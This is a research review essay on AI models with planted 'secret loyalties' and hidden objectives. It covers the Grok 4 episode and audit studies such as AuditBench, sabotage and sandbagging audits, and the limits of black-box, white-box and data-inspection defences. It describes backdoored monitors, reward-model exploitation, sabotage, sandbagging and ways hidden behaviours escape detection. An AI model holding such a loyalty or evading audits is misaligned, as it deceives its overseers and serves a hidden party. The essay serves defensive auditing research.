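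In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (2026), Dave Banerjee estimates that the list has perhaps 25 high-priority candidates, drawn from senior officials in hostile states, senior officials in the US and allied countries, and the leaders of AI companies. Adding every technical insider with access to a leading company's training systems would bring the total to between 500 and 2,000, though Banerjee gives these people low priority. Both figures are rough judgements.

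*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* (2026) allows the principal to be a named person, an organisation or a role. If the role is the US presidency, for example, the person who benefits changes when a new president takes office. The paper also describes three forms of loyalty. A model might promote the principal's interests, obey the principal more readily than it obeys others, or think too highly of the principal. An examiner who looked only for flattering descriptions could miss the first two.

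A model that obeys its principal more readily than it obeys others needs some way to recognise the principal. An examiner could exploit this by making the same improper request while posing as each candidate in turn, then checking whether the model complied more often for one of them. According to the essay, a competent attacker would have prepared the model for obvious versions of this test, so the impersonation would have to be realistic.

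An examiner with access to the model's internals can also look for the principal there. Kwon proposes comparing how a model reasons about actions that help a candidate with how it reasons about actions that harm the same candidate, and checking whether the difference exceeds the normal variation in its attitudes towards people and organisations. Another proposal is to build a probe that responds to the concept of authority or deference and see whether descriptions of one candidate activate it.

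### The cost of testing every candidate

A list of principals settles only half of what an examiner needs to know. The loyalty may show only under certain conditions, so Lamerton and Roger give the number of combinations to test as

number of tests = |C| × |A|

where |C| is the number of plausible activation conditions and |A| the number of possible principals. They mention 20 automated conversations as a reasonable amount for each combination. With 25 principals and 40 conditions, that makes 25 × 40 × 20 = 20,000 conversations. With 2,000 principals, it makes 1.6 million. A large developer could probably afford the smaller number, but 40 is an arbitrary figure, and activation conditions are much harder to list than principals. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical and suggest starting with the most plausible threats.

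False alarms also add up. If a test wrongly flagged a clean model for 5 per cent of principals, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm among 25 principals would be

1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.72

or 72 per cent. With 2,000 principals, the examiner could expect about 100 false alarms.

A model has read far more about a US president than about a junior minister in a small country, so it will represent the two differently even if it is loyal to neither. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to tell a loyalty from ordinary knowledge of this kind. Behaviour can also mislead. Lamerton and Roger found that models they had not trained to be loyal sometimes gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts.

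The usual remedy is a matched control, in which the examiner repeats the test with a similar person or organisation in place of the suspected principal and compares the results. This works best if a close match exists, such as a rival of similar prominence for a politician. The company that built the model has no close match, because no other company has the same relationship to the model.

### Grok 4 and the question of intent

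Grok 4 shows how a model's relation to its developer can complicate classification. In July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) described in *Grok* how he asked the model whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and asked for a one-word answer. Although the question did not mention Elon Musk, the model searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel".

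Other users saw similar searches when they asked about abortion or US immigration, but not when they asked about the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* (2025) quotes the line "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered" from the model's visible reasoning.

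An examiner could easily have taken this behavior for a secret loyalty. Musk was an obvious candidate for the principal, the behavior appeared only on some topics, and xAI had not told users about it. The model also looked up what Musk had said instead of relying on fixed opinions. That matters because *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* counts a model as loyal only if it would keep following the principal after the principal changed their mind. By that test, a model that values animal welfare for its own sake is not loyal to a principal who happens to share that concern.

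Other observations suggested an accident. Willison obtained Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. It did not mention Musk, and it included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. The behaviour was also inconsistent. Another user reported that the model had searched for Grok's own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom "you" support, the model wrote a long comparison of both sides. Willison guessed that the model knew Musk owned the company that built it, and turned to Musk's views when asked for its own.

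xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. When a user asked "What do you think?", the company said, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction to the system prompt that answers must come from independent analysis. The Decoder reports that two days earlier, the company had called the behaviour undesirable for a "truth-seeking AI" and promised a fix to the underlying model.

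This explanation fits the evidence well, especially the effect of the question's wording. The model also displayed its searches to users, which would make a loyalty harder to hide. But a deliberately planted loyalty could also depend on wording, and outsiders had no training records to check the company's account against. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of xAI for its lack of safety reporting on Grok 4, which Samuel Marks, a researcher at rival Anthropic, called "reckless".

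If accidental loyalties turn out to be common, they could make deliberate ones easier to deny. An insider whose name came up in an audit could say the model had picked up the loyalty by accident, which would sound more plausible the more often that person appeared in the training data. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that signs of concealment would be more incriminating than the loyalty itself.

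### How hard is defence?

Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues examined four kinds of defence and found weaknesses in each.

| Defence | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting training data | A chance to find planted examples | Harmless-looking data can pass on a trait |
| Testing behaviour | A comparison between likely principals and matched controls | The tests have to cover many situations, and the model may recognise them as tests |
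| Examining internals | A search for a party whose interests carry special weight | Ordinary knowledge can look similar, and a narrow loyalty may leave little trace |
| Monitoring the model in use | Limits on what a loyal model can do without anyone noticing | The attacker may also have tampered with the monitor |

The last, practical weakness is that developers often use one AI model to monitor another, and the monitor can have a backdoor too. Kwon and colleagues cite an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier meant to block harmful content. They recommend that governments buy models from several suppliers and get their testing tools from someone other than the developer of the model being tested. Banerjee and Aarne also consider the available defences underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives alone will fund better ones.

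How well data inspection works depends partly on how many examples an attacker needs. Kwon expects that instilling a goal takes more data than linking a trigger to a behaviour, which would give filters more chances to catch something. A reader of Kwon's essay disagreed, arguing that models have already learned who the major powers are and what they want, and that their training data describes many people with hidden agendas. Kwon conceded that models already have this knowledge but maintained that getting a model to pursue a principal's interests reliably is harder than teaching it to recognise them, though how much harder is unknown.

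Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, in which training gives a model harmful goals that nobody intended. One reason he gives is that the list of possible principals is short, whereas nobody can list the goals that might arise by accident. Chip testers, by contrast, can list the accidental faults but not the deliberate ones.

Banerjee also points out that an attacker is unlikely to compromise every leading company at once. A buyer could give the same task to models from several companies and investigate any disagreement, whereas accidental misalignment might affect all the models in the same way. This comparison would not work if one company's models became so much better than the rest that no other model could check them, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not.

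Banerjee gives two further reasons, both about the attacker. He expects an attacker to need an AI system for much of the technical work of instilling a loyalty, so defenders could look for the request in the system's chat logs. Catching the attacker once may also be enough, since the company can dismiss that person and retrain the model. Both reasons are stronger when the attacker is an ordinary employee than when it is a chief executive, who may control the logs, or a foreign state, which can send somebody else. Banerjee's remaining reason is that a method for instilling loyalties might come with a way of detecting them, though he describes this as a weak claim.

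Kwon adds that a loyal model would probably have to pass its loyalty on to later models to do the greatest harm. It could help its principal in many ways, but it could pass on its loyalty only by affecting how later models are trained, so defenders know to monitor that training.

These arguments do not contradict Kwon and colleagues' assessment of current defences. Banerjee claims only that loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, and is not confident that the leading companies have the necessary monitoring and security in place. One consideration against Banerjee's claim is that an attacker who knows which tests defenders use can adapt to them, whereas training does not.

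## Audits of models given a hidden loyalty or behaviour

To measure how often an audit would catch a secret loyalty, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. They therefore give a model a hidden behaviour and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In a black-box audit, the auditors can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. In a white-box audit, they can also examine its internals.

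Banerjee and Aarne expect black-box tests alone to miss both basic backdoors and sophisticated secret loyalties, and recommend combining white-box tests with inspection of the training data. So far, the evidence is stronger for inspecting training data than for white-box tests.

### The 2025 auditing game

In an early exercise of this kind, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues had four teams investigate a model with a hidden objective that the teams knew nothing about (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

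The model's objective was to get high scores from its reward model, a program that rates its answers during training. It had learned a long list of odd preferences attributed to reward models, such as favouring chocolate in recipes and penalising advice to see a doctor, and it acted on most of them. An auditor who noticed chocolate in an omelette still had to discover why it was there. This was not a secret loyalty, because the objective served no outside party, but an auditor who suspects a loyalty also has to infer a common motive from individual odd answers.

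According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, asking the model directly about its objective never worked under realistic conditions, but examining its internals with sparse autoencoders could reveal the objective.

A human team can't play the same auditing game twice, because it knows the answer after the first attempt. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, therefore gave the task to an AI agent that could talk to the model, examine its internals and search its training data. The agent succeeded in 13 per cent of its runs, and often failed because it stuck to an early guess. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The tools for examining internals and searching the training data mattered most.

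These two kinds of tool were less independent than they seem. The model's training data included documents about the reward models' supposed preferences, and the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder built from that data but failed with one built from other text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that the successful autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way to search the data. A buyer who has the model's weights but not its training data could not have built that autoencoder.

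Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited the model again with a tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences. They built the tool without the telltale documents, and agents using it could find the objective without seeing any training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the tool to the answer and read that this was a case of "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders built from the same general text did not reliably help.

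This is probably the best evidence that a white-box audit can uncover a hidden motive without the training data, but the researchers applied the tool at a layer where earlier work had already located signs of the objective. At a later layer, the tool's output mentioned individual preferences but not the reward model. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The output also contains made-up details, so the tool's users look for recurring themes instead of trusting single statements.

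Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could search all the training data. Those with all the data mostly looked at the post-training data, apparently because they assumed the problem had started there, but the revealing documents were in the pretraining data. Knowing the insertion stage would have saved these agents a lot of work.

### AuditBench

AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, is a much larger test, with 56 models that cover 14 hidden behaviours in four versions each. All are based on Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, and their answers seldom disclose the behaviour when someone asks about it. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Two resemble narrow forms of loyalty: a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

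An AI agent investigated each model and then listed ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent made 16 attempts at each model with each of 13 sets of tools, which comes to

56 × 16 × 13 = 11,648 runs

In every set, the agent could hold ordinary conversations with the model. All but one added a further tool. Three of these tools change how the auditor prompts the model:

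- Prefilling lets the auditor write the beginning of the model's answer.
- User sampling makes the model write a user's message instead of an answer.
- Text completion has the model continue a piece of plain text outside any conversation.

The researchers also built an assisted version of each, in which a second AI model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and collected the results for the agent.

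| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| With prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| With assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| With assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| With assisted text completion | 58.0% |

The tools in the table are all black-box. White-box tools did less well. The 56 models fall into four groups according to how the researchers prepared them. In the easiest group, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but in two of the other groups they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The worst tool, which pushes the model's activations in the direction of honesty, reduced the agent's overall success rate to 22.3 per cent.

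How the models were prepared mattered about as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group is most like a future model with a real hidden behaviour, so the overall averages are a poor forecast of how an audit of one would go.

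Some individual results are more encouraging. When the agent conversed with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers, it rarely noticed the behaviour, because the model behaved normally with everyone else. With assisted user sampling, the model wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different companies and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour. The model's own output had in effect given the agent the activation condition, which a tester does not get from a chip with a rare trigger.

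White-box tools did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs by conversation alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. However, it identified the behaviour in 15 runs with assisted prefilling and in 15 with assisted text completion.

The scoring was generous, since even a successful run usually included some wrong guesses among its ten, and a real auditor would have to check all ten. Every model in AuditBench also had a hidden behaviour, so the agent never had to decide whether a model was clean, and the success rates don't measure false alarms.

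### Why good tools helped the agent less

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by running the tool in a fixed way and asking a language model whether the output contained strong evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well in this test but hardly improved the agent's results. The researchers call this a tool-to-agent gap and found three reasons for it.

The agent often underused its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When it used prefilling, it often chose an opening that the model would probably have written anyway. The assisted versions worked better largely because the agent no longer had to think of good inputs.

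A tool could also distract the agent. One set of tools gave it summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditing program that mostly tests whether a model will take opportunities for sabotage. Agents that read these summaries questioned the model themselves about a third as often as agents without Petri. They recognised a model that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but recognised a model preoccupied with animal welfare in 37 of 64, down from 60. The overall success rate fell to 30.9 per cent.

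Finally, the agent sometimes saw the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. Petri's summaries plainly described one model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent took this for flattery. It is easier to recognise evidence for a known behaviour than to think of the right explanation.

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that several generations of larger models have since surpassed. A stronger agent might make better use of the same tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow.

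### A loyal model and five levels of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger's study is the closest of the three to a real search for a secret loyalty. Their models, which have 1.5 billion, 7 billion or 32 billion weights, encourage extreme action for one politician's benefit, but only if the user is already inclined to it. In tests, each model showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of conversations where the user was so inclined. The rate was at most 2.5 per cent where the user was not, and at most 1 per cent where the conversation concerned a different politician.

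Lamerton and Roger applied five fixed black-box tests, including direct questions and prefilling, at each of five levels of auditor knowledge. Each test had ten prompts written by hand, each run three times, so every model gave 150 responses per level. The table shows the share of responses that revealed the loyalty.

| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
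| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can be secretly loyal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | The activation condition as well | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | The principal, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | Both the principal and the condition | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Direct questions to the middle-sized model produced the best single result at level 4, revealing the loyalty in 5 of 30 responses (17 per cent).

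With 150 responses, a result of zero does not rule out a low detection rate. If each response had independently had a 2 per cent chance of revealing the loyalty, all 150 would have failed to do so about 5 per cent of the time:

0.98^150 ≈ 0.05

Auditors who knew the activation condition still found nothing. The condition includes a wish to help a particular politician, and an auditor who doesn't know which one can meet it only by luck. This supports the view of Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues that the principal helps defenders detect a loyalty, although in this case it helped only a little.

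Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, which can simulate long conversations instead of relying on fixed prompts. At the first three levels, it never got a model to show the loyalty, and its scores for the loyal models were close to those for untrained ones.

### False alarms on untrained models

At level 5, Petri's agent knew everything and posed as the politician's angry supporters, who wanted help with something drastic. Lamerton and Roger read the conversations themselves and found the loyal behaviour in 40 per cent of those with the smallest model, 50 per cent with the middle one and 40 per cent with the largest. But a version of the smallest model that had not been trained to be loyal gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its conversations. Each model had 20 conversations, so the clean model gave such answers in 14 and its loyal counterpart in eight, and an auditor relying on these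 numbers would have accused the wrong model.

The likely explanation is that the clean model had weak safeguards and would have helped almost anyone who pressed it hard enough. A harmful answer that favours a politician shows that the model will give harmful answers, but not that it did so because of who the politician was.

The fixed tests produced no false alarms on untrained models at any level, but only after people had checked the results against the known answer. A confession counted only if it named the right politician, condition and behaviour. This mattered because models questioned this way often invent a hidden objective. An AI judge that had the correct description flagged 106 responses across all the models, and 35 of them were wrong. A real auditor would not have the correct description and would have to work out which confessions to believe.

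### Other principals as controls

Lamerton and Roger repeated the fixed tests on the 7-billion-weight model at level 5 with the names of four other politicians, as matched controls to separate loyalty from general willingness. The loyalty showed in 18 per cent of responses when the tests named the true principal, and in 4 to 8 per cent for each of the other politicians.

The true principal scored higher than one alternative, with nine of 50 responses (18 per cent) against four of 50 (8 per cent), but these samples are small. If the model had treated the two politicians alike, a gap at least this large in the true principal's favour would still have occurred by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The evidence is stronger than that figure suggests, because all four alternatives scored lower and a separate audit with Petri agreed on three of its four measures. At level 4, however, the Petri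 audit found no meaningful difference between the politicians, so the control worked only when the auditor also knew the activation condition.

These controls partly replace a trusted reference. The auditor compares the model with itself, so nobody has to supply a clean version, and a model with weak safeguards should score about the same for every name. But the auditor needs many answers to see a difference, because the answer about another politician only estimates how the model would treat the suspected principal if it were not loyal. With a clean chip design, a single mismatch is informative.

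The choice of control also matters. Another version of Lamerton and Roger's 7-billion-weight model had a less precise loyalty and showed the behaviour in 19 per cent of conversations about other politicians, although the true rate may be nearer 13 per cent because the AI judge tended to overcount. The behaviour was most common with politicians who resembled the principal. It appeared in nine of 17 conversations about one of them, and in none of 11 about another.

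A close match to the principal would otherwise be the best control, but it is also the one the model's loyalty is most likely to extend to. An auditor who used only the closest match might therefore find no difference and clear a loyal model. Using several controls at different distances from the principal would be safer but would require more tests.

### Inspecting the training data

A model's developer can also look for a loyalty in the training data. Lamerton and Roger asked a language model to rate training conversations from 1 to 5 by how worrying they were. They drew 100 conversations at random from each of three datasets with different shares of planted examples.

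| Planted share of the data | Conversations with the top rating | Of these, planted |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These are good results, because the monitor was not told which politician or what kind of loyalty to look for. Black-box tests on models trained on the same datasets did much worse. At level 4, no fixed test revealed the loyalty in more than one of 30 responses. At level 5, Petri revealed it in only one of the three models, in three of 20 conversations.

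The results would look less impressive in a large dataset with few planted examples. In each sample, the monitor gave the top rating to two harmless conversations, or about 2 per cent of them. It caught perhaps 40 per cent of the planted ones, judging by how many a random sample should contain. With the same rates, a million conversations that included 100 planted ones would produce

false alarms: 999,900 × 0.02 ≈ 20,000

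correct alarms: 100 × 0.4 = 40

so only about one flagged conversation in 500 would be planted. A developer could still benefit, because one confirmed example is enough to start an investigation, but somebody would have to find it among the false alarms.

The planted conversations were also conspicuous, since they encouraged extreme acts. A conversation that recommends one company's product looks much more like ordinary text.

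### Why black-box tools did well in one study and badly in the other

Black-box tools did best in AuditBench, yet Lamerton and Roger's black-box tests mostly failed. Much of the difference comes from how wide a range of situations triggers each model's hidden behaviour. Several AuditBench behaviours appear in ordinary conversation, and the agent found flattery and self-promotion reliably without any special tool. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger tested appears only when the user has extreme views and wants to act on them, and the right politician is involved. A varied set of prompts is unlikely to produce that whole combination by chance, just as a varied set of test inputs is unlikely to set off a chip trigger that depends on several signals at once.

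AuditBench's context-dependent behaviours fit this explanation. Sheshadri and colleagues report that ordinary conversation often failed to bring out some behaviours, including the preference for Russia. The model that praised Anthropic's researchers is an exception, because user sampling exposed its condition. Lamerton and Roger used a similar technique, in which the model writes both sides of a conversation, but it revealed nothing at the first three levels. A broader search might have done better, since their version started from a few handwritten questions about loyalty, while AuditBench's assisted tool supplied many varied contexts.

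The two studies also counted success differently. AuditBench counted a whole investigation as a success if one of ten guesses was right. Lamerton and Roger counted individual responses and required each to match the loyalty in detail, so their 17 per cent is not comparable with AuditBench's 58 per cent. An auditor who got five revealing answers out of 30 might well have recognised the loyalty.

Black-box tools did not do well everywhere in AuditBench. Their gains came mainly from two of the four groups of models and largely disappeared in the hardest group. They were still the best tools tested there, but Lamerton and Roger tested no white-box tools, so their study can't show whether such tools would have done better or worse.

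### White-box tests since mid-2026

Lamerton and Roger hope other researchers will try white-box methods on their models. In their conference abstract, they describe such audits, together with data monitoring, as probably necessary. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a white-box audit of these models.

The nearest recent work is a method that needs the ability to fine-tune a model but does not read its internals. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model relearns a behaviour it already has more easily than it learns a new one. They fine-tune the suspect on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour but let only a small, randomly chosen share of the adjustable weights change. They then calculate

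R = behaviour score after limited fine-tuning / behaviour score after full fine-tuning

and compare R with the result for another model or another behaviour. A high value suggests that the behaviour was already there.

One test used an openly available model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5 per cent of the adjustable weights free to change, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two behaviours the model was not known to have, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. The method also distinguished the 14-billion-weight versions of seven AuditBench models from the clean model they came from, even though the examples only resembled the hidden behaviours.

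The model that favours Russia was not among the seven, which the researchers chose partly because those models displayed their behaviours clearly. An auditor also has to guess roughly what the behaviour is before using the method. Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

Other results suggest that white-box tools help auditors find some hidden behaviours but not others. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of clinical test models with planted biases. All three white-box methods helped the auditing agent on models biased by race, but one of them, which alters the model's activations, made the agent less successful on models biased by age. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), black-box access was not enough for a team to identify which of ten models were deliberately underperforming in tests.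 Several white-box methods looked promising, but the researchers tried most of them only after they knew which models were underperforming.

### From test models to frontier models

One audit did involve a model close to the frontier at the time. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing procedure on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three that sabotaged work at Anthropic and two that were benign. A researcher who did not know which were which had two hours and about 2,100 conversations generated by an automated auditor. He identified all five correctly, which random guessing would do about once in 32 attempts.

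Without him, the automated auditor would have identified only one of the three sabotaging models. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but lost it when condensing thousands of conversations into averages and a summary. Evidence of a loyalty that shows in a handful of conversations could easily be lost in the same way.

The test was easier than a search for a secret loyalty because the saboteurs did not conceal their sabotage. Some of their outputs stated the aim outright, and the saboteurs also misbehaved in some work unrelated to Anthropic. However, the benign variants misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out.

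Test models may also differ from real cases because their behaviours come from narrow fine-tuning, which can leave unusually clear traces. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that how easily researchers can interpret a test model depends strongly on how it was trained, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours help equally with natural ones. Kane and colleagues' result on false claims about running code is some evidence that such tools can help with natural behaviours, since nobody had planted that one for the test.

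Frontier models could be harder to audit than the models in these studies. They are better at recognising tests, and an attacker with more resources could probably produce a more reliable loyalty than Lamerton and Roger did. Their models showed the loyalty less often in Petri's conversations than in their own test set, so some audits may have missed it because it was fragile. But auditors can use frontier models too, and the agents in these studies were weaker than those now available, so whether stronger models make audits harder or easier overall has yet to be measured.
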